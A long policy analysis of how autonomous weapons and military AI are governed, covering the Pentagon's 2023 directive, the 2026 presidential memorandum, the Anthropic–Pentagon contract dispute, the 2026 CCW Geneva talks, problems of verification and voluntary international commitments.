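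In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished one in private, but the 2023 version is still the best public guide to what American forces are allowed to do.

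### Which weapons need senior approval

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) criticizes the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". But the Pentagon's directive does define them, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

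For the first decision, the officials check the design. The weapon has to finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator. The way it chooses targets has to account for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who interferes. For the second, they check the results of those tests and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended.

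Four kinds of weapon don't need these approvals:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, which attack only targets an operator has selected.
- **Supervised defences for bases and crewed vehicles or ships**, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They may fire only at equipment, and only against sudden or massed attacks.
- **Supervised defences for crewless vehicles and ships**, which may also fire only at equipment.
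- **Non-lethal weapons that don't use physical force**, such as jammers, when forces use them against equipment.

The directive doesn't apply at all to unarmed platforms, mines or cyber tools.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on what it means for an operator to select a target. Under the directive, choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank does not. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile might therefore be semi-autonomous over an empty desert road and harder to classify over a busy one.

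### Human judgment without a human in the loop

All these weapons, whether or not they are exempt from senior approval, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior approval, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

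The directive's text supports Horowitz. It sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further operator input, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they design the software, choose the area and decide how long the weapon may search. The directive also requires trained operators, clear controls and data that relevant staff can audit.

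One argument for leaving "appropriate" vague is that no single standard suits every weapon. A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, so requiring approval of each shot would make it useless. But a rule that gave the gun enough freedom would be far too loose for a drone searching for targets over a town. The vagueness also lets officials who badly want a weapon call almost any level of judgment appropriate.

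The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules in June 2026. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also put the senior reviews into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The House version left more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not passed the bill on 8 December, when the committee released a text negotiated with the House (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

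A strict reading of the Senate's wording would rule out a drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link, because nobody could supervise or stop it. The 2023 directive has no such rule and lets officials approve the drone if they trust the limits people set before launch.

### A tracking ship, a search drone and a target list

The table applies the 2023 directive to three systems like those in earlier sections, assuming that American forces operate them.

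| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed ship that follows a submarine | No | No |
| Drone that searches for its own targets | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Program that ranks targets for officers | Only if it is part of a weapon system | No |

The directive does not cover a ship like Sea Hunter because it carries no weapons, no matter how independently it steers or whose submarine it follows. Its successors will carry their equipment in shipping containers, so the Navy could bring a ship under the directive by loading a container of missiles and remove it by unloading them. Without senior approval, the Navy could also fit a human-supervised gun that automatically defends the ship against equipment, which arguably includes a speedboat with people aboard.

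A search drone needs both approvals. So does a drone that can search but normally follows a target its pilot has marked, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to weapons with no autonomous mode. An existing drone that gains a search mode through a software update needs approval as if it were new. However, the directive covers only what the Pentagon's own forces do and leaves foreign sales to existing procedures, so it doesn't govern how Ukrainian soldiers use the American-designed Hornet.

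A program such as Maven doesn't need senior approval, whether it is part of a weapon system or ordinary planning software. If it is part of a weapon system, it counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition includes pointing out possible targets to operators and ranking those they have selected. The directive's rules on testing, clear displays and auditable data would then apply. If it is planning software, none of the directive applies. Testers working under the directive might have asked how the program showed the age of a record, which was a serious problem at the school in Minab.

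CSIS argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee similarly wanted the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." It would extend the directive to systems such as Maven, which probably affect the most people.

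### Legal reviews, and software that keeps changing

The United States hasn't ratified Additional Protocol I, so the protocol's duty to review new weapons doesn't bind it, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. The service or agency that wants the weapon arranges the review, and the Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but at most a few dozen are publicly known to review weapons regularly.

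States publish very little about the results of their weapons reviews. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, write that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a review that listed what confused a drone's camera would help an enemy build decoys. But a state could publish how many reviews it carried out and how many weapons it rejected or restricted without revealing much that an enemy could use.

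Software also changes after lawyers and officials have approved it. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. For smaller changes, testers check that important safety features still work as well as before.

Many small updates to a system can add up to a large change. Suppose a search drone mistakes each lookalike for a target 1 percent of the time. Engineers retrain it every month to recognise new kinds of camouflage, and each version makes this mistake 10 percent more often than the one before. After a year the error rate is 1 percent × 1.1¹², or about 3.1 percent, and the chance of at least one false match on a flight over 20 lookalikes has risen from 18 to 47 percent.

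The directive handles this sensibly on paper, because it compares the current weapon with the version officials approved, not with last month's version. Someone has to keep making that comparison, and under the Senate bill the Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the work. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Could a supplier's contract do the job of a law?

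Anthropic tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with its model Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then wanted to change the contract to remove Anthropic's safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still disputing the terms of its use.

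In June, Trump's memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. These agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that can't do without such a company may make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's assistants.

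The government has a reasonable argument, since soldiers could die if a company switched off their software during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses well, and no American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so the contract was one of the few places to set a limit. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that AI companies don't oppose such weapons altogether but think the weapons aren't ready yet.

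Even so, a contract is a poor substitute for a law. The Pentagon can turn to another supplier, as it turned to OpenAI after this dispute. A supplier also can't see enough to enforce its terms. According to Transformer, a source told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers (programs that screen how people use a model) couldn't confirm that a person had reviewed a target before a strike, or block a use the government had decided was legal. And the people the terms were meant to protect aren't parties to the contract, so they would have little chance of enforcing it.

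The dispute may have been more useful as a warning. Liang links the Senate's sudden interest in these rules to growing unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy.

### Citizens at home and foreigners abroad

Anthropic's safeguard covered surveillance inside the United States, where American law also protects people much more. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to respect laws "safeguarding the privacy of American citizens". It also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this helps a foreigner only if some other law makes the surveillance unlawful. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

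If the Pentagon collected the phone records of everyone in Ohio and scored each person as a possible militant, residents could challenge it in court under the Constitution, but people in a foreign city would have no such case. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" of its AI therefore accepts weaker legal protection for people abroad.

A country can choose to protect foreigners from its own surveillance. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the right to private communications binds the country's foreign intelligence service when it monitors foreigners abroad, and parliament had to rewrite the law. Foreign journalists were among those who brought the case. No treaty required the ruling, and it protects people only from German agencies.

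Unlike the rules on surveillance, the rules on attacks apply regardless of nationality. International humanitarian law protects all civilians, and the Pentagon's directive requires weapon designers to consider the risk to anyone who isn't a target. A foreign civilian abroad therefore has more legal protection against a strike than against the surveillance that could put them on a target list.

Some foreigners also have a government with influence in Washington. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that an accident with a hastily approved weapon could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident, and asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in their territory. The risk of losing this access gives the Pentagon a selfish reason to protect civilians in allied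 countries such as Japan or Germany, but it did not help families in Minab, Iran.

The European Union has a much broader AI law than the United States, but it doesn't cover armed forces either. The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the act can apply only to the police version. Its preamble says that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. National rules and the law of war therefore govern European armies' use of AI.

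### The best case for national rules

A government can act quickly, which is useful when engineers change military AI software every few weeks. A minister can ban a risky use in an afternoon, and Trump's memorandum allowed 90 days to rewrite the main American policy on autonomous weapons.

National reviewers can also read a weapon's secret code, watch its failed tests and question its designers, none of which a navy would allow a foreign inspector to do. A state also commands the people who use the weapon. The directive requires American commanders to use each weapon only as officials approved it, and not to modify it for other uses without permission. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can face a court martial and a company that breaks its contract can lose it, while international agreements rarely have such direct penalties.

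The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could strengthen or weaken this discipline. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

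The services' drone programmes are now scattered. Putting one headquarters in charge could give them one set of boundaries, one log of accidents and one accountable general. But its mission in the memo is to build cheap crewless systems rapidly and win "the cost exchange". A commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly may see every review as a delay, so the reviewers should probably report to someone else.

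### Waivers, secrecy and repeal

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any one of the officials who conduct them. During a war, almost every commander can describe a need as urgent. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Since the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to give notice of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This requirement makes it harder to use waivers quietly, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block them.

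Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

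Legislators with security clearances could check on the public's behalf, but the law often stops them. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive a report within 72 hours after its government authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations. Malik and colleagues want legislators to question the weapon's reviewers in person, because a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than in a written summary. They say they know of no direct test of this idea.

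An administration can easily remove rules that its predecessor wrote. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with his own less than two years later, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes. A law is harder to repeal because Congress has to agree, but Congress can't always control what the Pentagon does before a law passes. For example, a new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if none passes.

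### National rules and the four tests

American rules can prevent much of the harm that American weapons would do to other countries, but they give the people at risk very little power to demand that protection. Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so foreign civilians depend on the Pentagon's own standards or on their government's influence in Washington.

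National rules have an advantage on the high seas because they apply to a country's forces wherever they operate. The Pentagon could extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to unarmed ships that track other vessels by deleting the exemption for unarmed platforms. But the change would govern only the American side of an encounter with a Chinese ship.

Some rules make sense for the United States even if its rivals don't follow them. Testing a drone before using it, for example, protects American soldiers as well as foreign civilians, whatever Russia does. The case for banning search drones depends more on what rivals do. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American military leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

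National rules can partly limit the spread of the technology, since the US government can attach conditions to weapons that American companies sell abroad. But they can't stop a Russian engineer from downloading a free recognition program and retraining it to find trucks.

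## The Geneva talks and agreements between governments

American rules bind only American forces. If Russia, China and other countries are to follow the same limits, governments have to agree on them. For autonomous weapons, they mostly try to do this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and a few other weapons through separate protocols. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. They were informal until a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

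### One objection is enough

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no government objects. A delegation can offer to drop its objection in return for softer wording, and such trades can weaken a draft considerably on its last day. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes consensus as a de facto veto for states that want to block progress. The CCW's newest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

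The rule's advantage is that any measure that passes has the agreement of the countries that build the weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Singapore's delegate making this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Singapore would like binding rules, but it thinks a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most capable weapons.

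Governments that lose patience with the Geneva talks can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Such treaties can also lose members, as when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the mine ban in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

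### What survived from the December draft

The chair of the experts' group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where the initials stand for the experts' group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems. It listed five measures that states should take to keep these weapons under human judgement and control:

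- Run each weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks.
- Make sure the system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Have a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
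- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Delegations had accepted this wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed. They adopted the final report on the evening of 4 September 2026, after In den Bosch had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The table compares the two texts, drawing partly on what delegations said about the report the following week.

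| December 2025 draft | Final report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably still there in some form |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The limit on targets was gone by July, and the perimeter probably went with it |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Missing, according to France |
| Review of weapons after major modifications | Missing, according to France |
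| No use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Missing or weaker, according to Brazil |
| No making, acquiring or transferring of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Removed on 3 September |

The limits on duration and area were the most likely to be kept, because governments had already accepted similar ones in the group's 2023 report. On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that one of the control measures essentially followed that report. Brazil, France, Cuba and Mexico all named things they found missing from the final version, but none named these limits.

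The limits on autonomous weapons are less certain. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that the July draft no longer restricted these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC also refers to four control measures in the July draft, while the December draft had five.

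The clause on mission parameters seems to have stayed in the draft until the final hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that draft paragraph 36(d) still allowed a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. A week later, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the subjects missing from the report that experts still had to discuss.

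This loss is serious because requiring the commander to set a search area does little good if the machine may then enlarge it. The search drone in the Ukrainian example meets 20 lookalikes per square kilometre and mistakes 1 percent of them for targets. Its commander approves a search of 10 square kilometres and accepts two expected false matches. If the drone finds nothing and widens its own search to 40 square kilometres, the expected number rises to eight, which nobody has agreed to.

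The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records In den Bosch explaining why he removed the clause on making and transferring weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" could have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore took out the whole paragraph and left it for future negotiations.

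France still found "clear prohibitions" in the report, but Brazil thought delegations had diluted them and regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. The July draft had required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, which matters for a drone whose software changes every month. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

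The report requires control and human judgement. Italy's delegate said people exercise these "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said they don't mean constant direct control in every phase. On that reading, people can exercise their judgement before launch, as under the Pentagon's directive. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report doesn't reflect all the group's progress, but describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

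### Which machines the definition covers

Paragraph 25 of the report defines such a system as at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention.

In den Bosch stated for the record that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A drone that can either follow a target its pilot has marked or search for one by itself is therefore covered, even if its army only ever uses the first mode. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the planners of an attack select and a category of targets within which the machine selects. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

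A networked sensor is the hardest case for the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this limited the definition to parts a weapon needs in order to work. It excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The newer wording, "operating together", is looser. Sari doubts that it conveys the same meaning, as In den Bosch told delegates it does.

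Suppose a navy has listening devices on the seabed of a strait. One detects a submarine, software on shore classifies the sound, and a crewless boat fires a torpedo without human approval. The next day, a different device detects another submarine and a different boat attacks it. As Sari points out, the combination that makes up the weapon changes from one attack to the next, and nobody can necessarily say in advance which components it will include. The word "capable" widens the definition further, because any device that could contribute to such an attack might count. Sari notes that states might then have to carry out weapons reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon, and that it is unclear whether governments intended this.

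A navy can't realistically review a listening device against every weapon it might be used with, but it could review the connection when someone links the device to a weapon that can fire without approval. The report leaves each government to work out this kind of review.

An unarmed tracking ship appears to fall outside, because surveillance alone involves no weapon or attack. This holds even if the ship reports a submarine's position to an aircraft, as long as the aircraft's crew decides whether to attack. If the ship's data went straight to a weapon that fired by itself, the ship's status would be as uncertain as that of the listening devices.

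The text under discussion in Geneva would not cover a stray drone that only flies to coordinates people entered, as the Ukrainian drones over Estonia apparently did, because such a drone doesn't select a target. The text would cover a drone that picks its own target at the end of the flight, but even the December clauses on perimeters and parameters would have done little against spoofing.

A target list also falls outside the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon when an officer approves each strike. The UN disarmament office's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* similarly separates autonomous weapons from AI that only draws an operator's attention to objects. The definition sets no minimum for how carefully the officer has to look. A 20-second check of a name on Lavender's list is enough to keep the process outside the Geneva rules, although the law of armed conflict still applies to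 the strike.

### The November outcome

The experts' report went to a review conference in November, where governments had to decide what to do with it. Pressure for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, it reported more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

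On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and nine countries abstained. The resolution isn't binding, and the word "instrument" made it easier to support because it could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. The legal news site Jurist cites a count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

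Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a new protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, the United States wanted five years and a non-binding result.

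On 21 November the conference gave the experts' group two years to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only once the draft is finished. The outcome matches Schialer's timetable but does not commit governments to his protocol. Switzerland, which presided, called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

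Writing the rules before deciding whether to make them binding has some merit, because governments can decide more easily once they have read the text. But consensus will be required again in 2028, so the United States or Russia could help write the rules, get them softened, and then refuse to make them binding.

### Does existing law already do the job?

Most of the disagreement is about whether international humanitarian law is enough. Russia thinks it is. Its delegate said in September that the law fully applies to weapons with AI, that there are no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. This is possible in principle, but the drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia and used against a group of vehicles and civilians offer little support for the claim.

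The United States gives more technical reasons. Its delegation wants the text to state legal rules accurately and points out that countries belong to different treaties. It asked for more time, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The group did run out of time on the question of when to review modified weapons. The requests are reasonable, but they also suit a country that prefers guidelines to a treaty.

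The seven states and their supporters reply that nobody wrote the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria wants to avoid a patchwork of national interpretations, and New Zealand wants common standards that last. Panama said that if the group only meant to repeat ten years of discussion, it should meet for no more than five days a year.

The two sides were closer on the December draft than this suggests. The draft called for states to limit how long and over how large an area a weapon operates, but it set no maximum for either. Russia could have accepted most of it and still chosen its own numbers. A treaty based on that draft would mainly have given other governments specific questions to ask, such as what limit a commander had set before a strike went wrong.

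The ICRC wants two rules that would go further. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude objects whose status can change, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but may have only civilians aboard in the afternoon. Under these rules, a drone in Ukraine could still search for tanks and radars by itself, but a pilot would have to select a pickup truck or a soldier as a target. Ukraine and Russia would both lose some ability to attack autonomously, since so much of the war now involves small groups of men and ordinary vehicles.

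Türkiye opposes a binding treaty and said the group's work should not become a step towards one. It has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not want to take on that protocol's duties by another route. It also wants to protect research, industry and source code. Turkish companies export many drones, and one of them makes the Kargu-2, so Türkiye also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

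China welcomed the report, said it supports developing rules within the CCW, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This left China free to join either side later. Britain praised the report and called for a new mandate with broad support, but did not ask for a treaty. It stressed the importance of legal, military and technical expertise and of keeping the consensus governments had just reached.

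France would accept a mandate to negotiate but said it would work with others on one that everybody could support. It favors dividing weapons into those that states should prohibit and those they should regulate. Germany had wanted more in the report but later called it an excellent result given how far apart governments had been. Both countries prefer a weaker text with the major powers to a stronger one without them. That preference is defensible in 2026 but will be harder to defend in 2028 if the major powers have used the two years to weaken the text further.

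### What an inspector could check

The CCW has no inspectors, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without any. Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year and count missile silos by satellite. Drones would be harder to count than missiles, which are large and number in the hundreds. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024.

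Inspectors can still check how many larger systems a country has. A crewless ship or a long-range drone needs a port or a runway, where they could compare serial numbers with a declared list. They would have much less success with foam and plywood drones built in a workshop.

Range depends on fuel, batteries, weight and wings, which inspectors can measure, and they could also watch a test flight. A range limit would keep some weapons from reaching other countries, but checking range wouldn't show whether a drone selects its own targets in flight.

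Test records could show the conditions under which engineers tested the software and how often it made mistakes. Inspectors could also run their own test. They might bring 1,000 pictures of tractors and buses and have the host country's software sort them on a computer the inspectors can't open, so that the code stays secret. Even if the software made no mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The host might refuse the test for fear of helping an enemy build decoys.

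Passing the test wouldn't prove much about the drones in the depot, because they may run different software. Inspectors can check by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested software and the software on the drones. A fingerprint is a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If 5 percent of 10,000 drones carried banned search software and inspectors checked 50 at random, they would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one.

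An army could keep the banned program on a memory stick and install it on its drones on the way to the front. Inspectors would then have no chance of finding it in the depot. Ten technicians who each needed a minute per drone could change all 10,000 in about 17 hours, so a day's notice of an inspection would be enough to remove the program again. The airframe, camera and processor would look the same with or without it. Counting works for missiles because an army can't turn a short-range missile into a long-range one overnight.

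Logs provide more direct evidence of what a weapon did. A log could record the area and time limit a commander set, the software version, and whether a person marked the target. An attack drone destroys its own log when it explodes, so a copy would have to come from the suspected army's launch station. The unmanned ship Sea Hunter would return with its log, but sharing it would show a foreign navy how long the ship had managed to follow that navy's submarine. States are more likely to give logs to a small group of investigators after a particular incident than to open them for routine inspection.

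All this makes a ban on having search software very hard to verify, and the less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Rules about visible conduct are easier to verify because other people can see a strike in a crowded town or a ship crossing a boundary, and the government responsible then has to explain it.

### Promises without a treaty

Governments have also made several voluntary commitments about military AI. Because these are not legally binding, they can cover much more than weapons.

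The broadest agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Under its ten measures, senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, staff should be able to audit the data and methods, and operators should learn not to rely too much on the machine. Armed forces should also define each system's uses, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Because the declaration covers military AI in general, it would apply both to a tracking ship and to software that ranks targets.

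Most of the declaration resembles what the Pentagon already required of its own weapons, so signing it required little change from the United States. It has no way to check compliance, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a more specific list of 20 principles. The United States and China, which have the largest AI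 programmes, did not sign.

The United Nations has also begun to discuss military uses of AI other than weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the more recent UN discussions as a new forum on norms for these uses. That forum could address target lists and surveillance, which the Geneva definition leaves out. So far it has produced an exchange of views but no specific limits for armed forces.

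The United States and China have also talked directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. Each government included the nuclear statement in its published account of the meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

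| Commitment | What governments put in writing | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten measures on oversight, testing, training and switching systems off | China, Russia |
| REAIM summit, 2026 | 20 principles | United States, China |
| UN resolution, 2024 | International law applies to military AI throughout its life | None by design |
| US–China statements, 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | All other nuclear powers |
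| US–China talks, November 2026 | General language about human control in China's account | All other countries |

The 2024 statement is short, but both governments published it, and it concerns a single decision that both can identify. In the 2026 promise, "military decisions made with AI" could mean anything from a nuclear launch to the route of a supply truck. An officer who glances at a target list for 20 seconds also counts as "involved". For the 2026 promise to change anything, the two governments will have to write down which decisions it covers and what the person has to do.

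Voluntary promises can still spread good practice among countries that want it, and governments can agree on them in months, while a treaty takes years. They are weakest where a government would gain by breaking them, because the only penalty is some loss of reputation.

### Agreements and the four tests

The Geneva rules would give other governments a common standard to hold an army to when a weapon that chose its own target harmed people abroad. They would not help the families in Minab, because officers approved that strike. The Political Declaration covers the software behind such strikes, but it gives foreign victims no claim against anyone. A protocol could add a duty to investigate and share the findings, whereas the December draft provided only for internal investigations.

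These agreements do little to regulate military AI in places that no state governs, such as the high seas. The Geneva text concerns armed conflict, so it wouldn't apply to an uncrewed ship that trails a submarine in peacetime. The Political Declaration would require the navy to test the ship and be able to stop it, but doesn't limit where the ship may go. Existing naval agreements on incidents at sea would fit this problem better if governments extended them to uncrewed vessels.

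When a state will restrain itself only if its rival does too, both have to be in the agreement. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes Russia and Ukraine as well as the United States and China, which is the best reason to accept its consensus rule. It can't produce a binding limit before 2028, and a limit on software would be hard to verify even then. The direct talks between Washington and Beijing include the right governments for an agreement on missile submarines, but neither has promised in writing to stop trailing the other's submarines.

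The spread of the technology has received the least attention. The paragraph on transferring weapons was among the first removed in September. Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised draft didn't mention the risk of such weapons reaching the wrong hands, and asked for more work on it. None of the voluntary texts controls exports. The new mandate allows governments to restore the transfer paragraph. If they do, exporters such as Türkiye and the United States would have to say whether they object to the rule or only to the word "shall".
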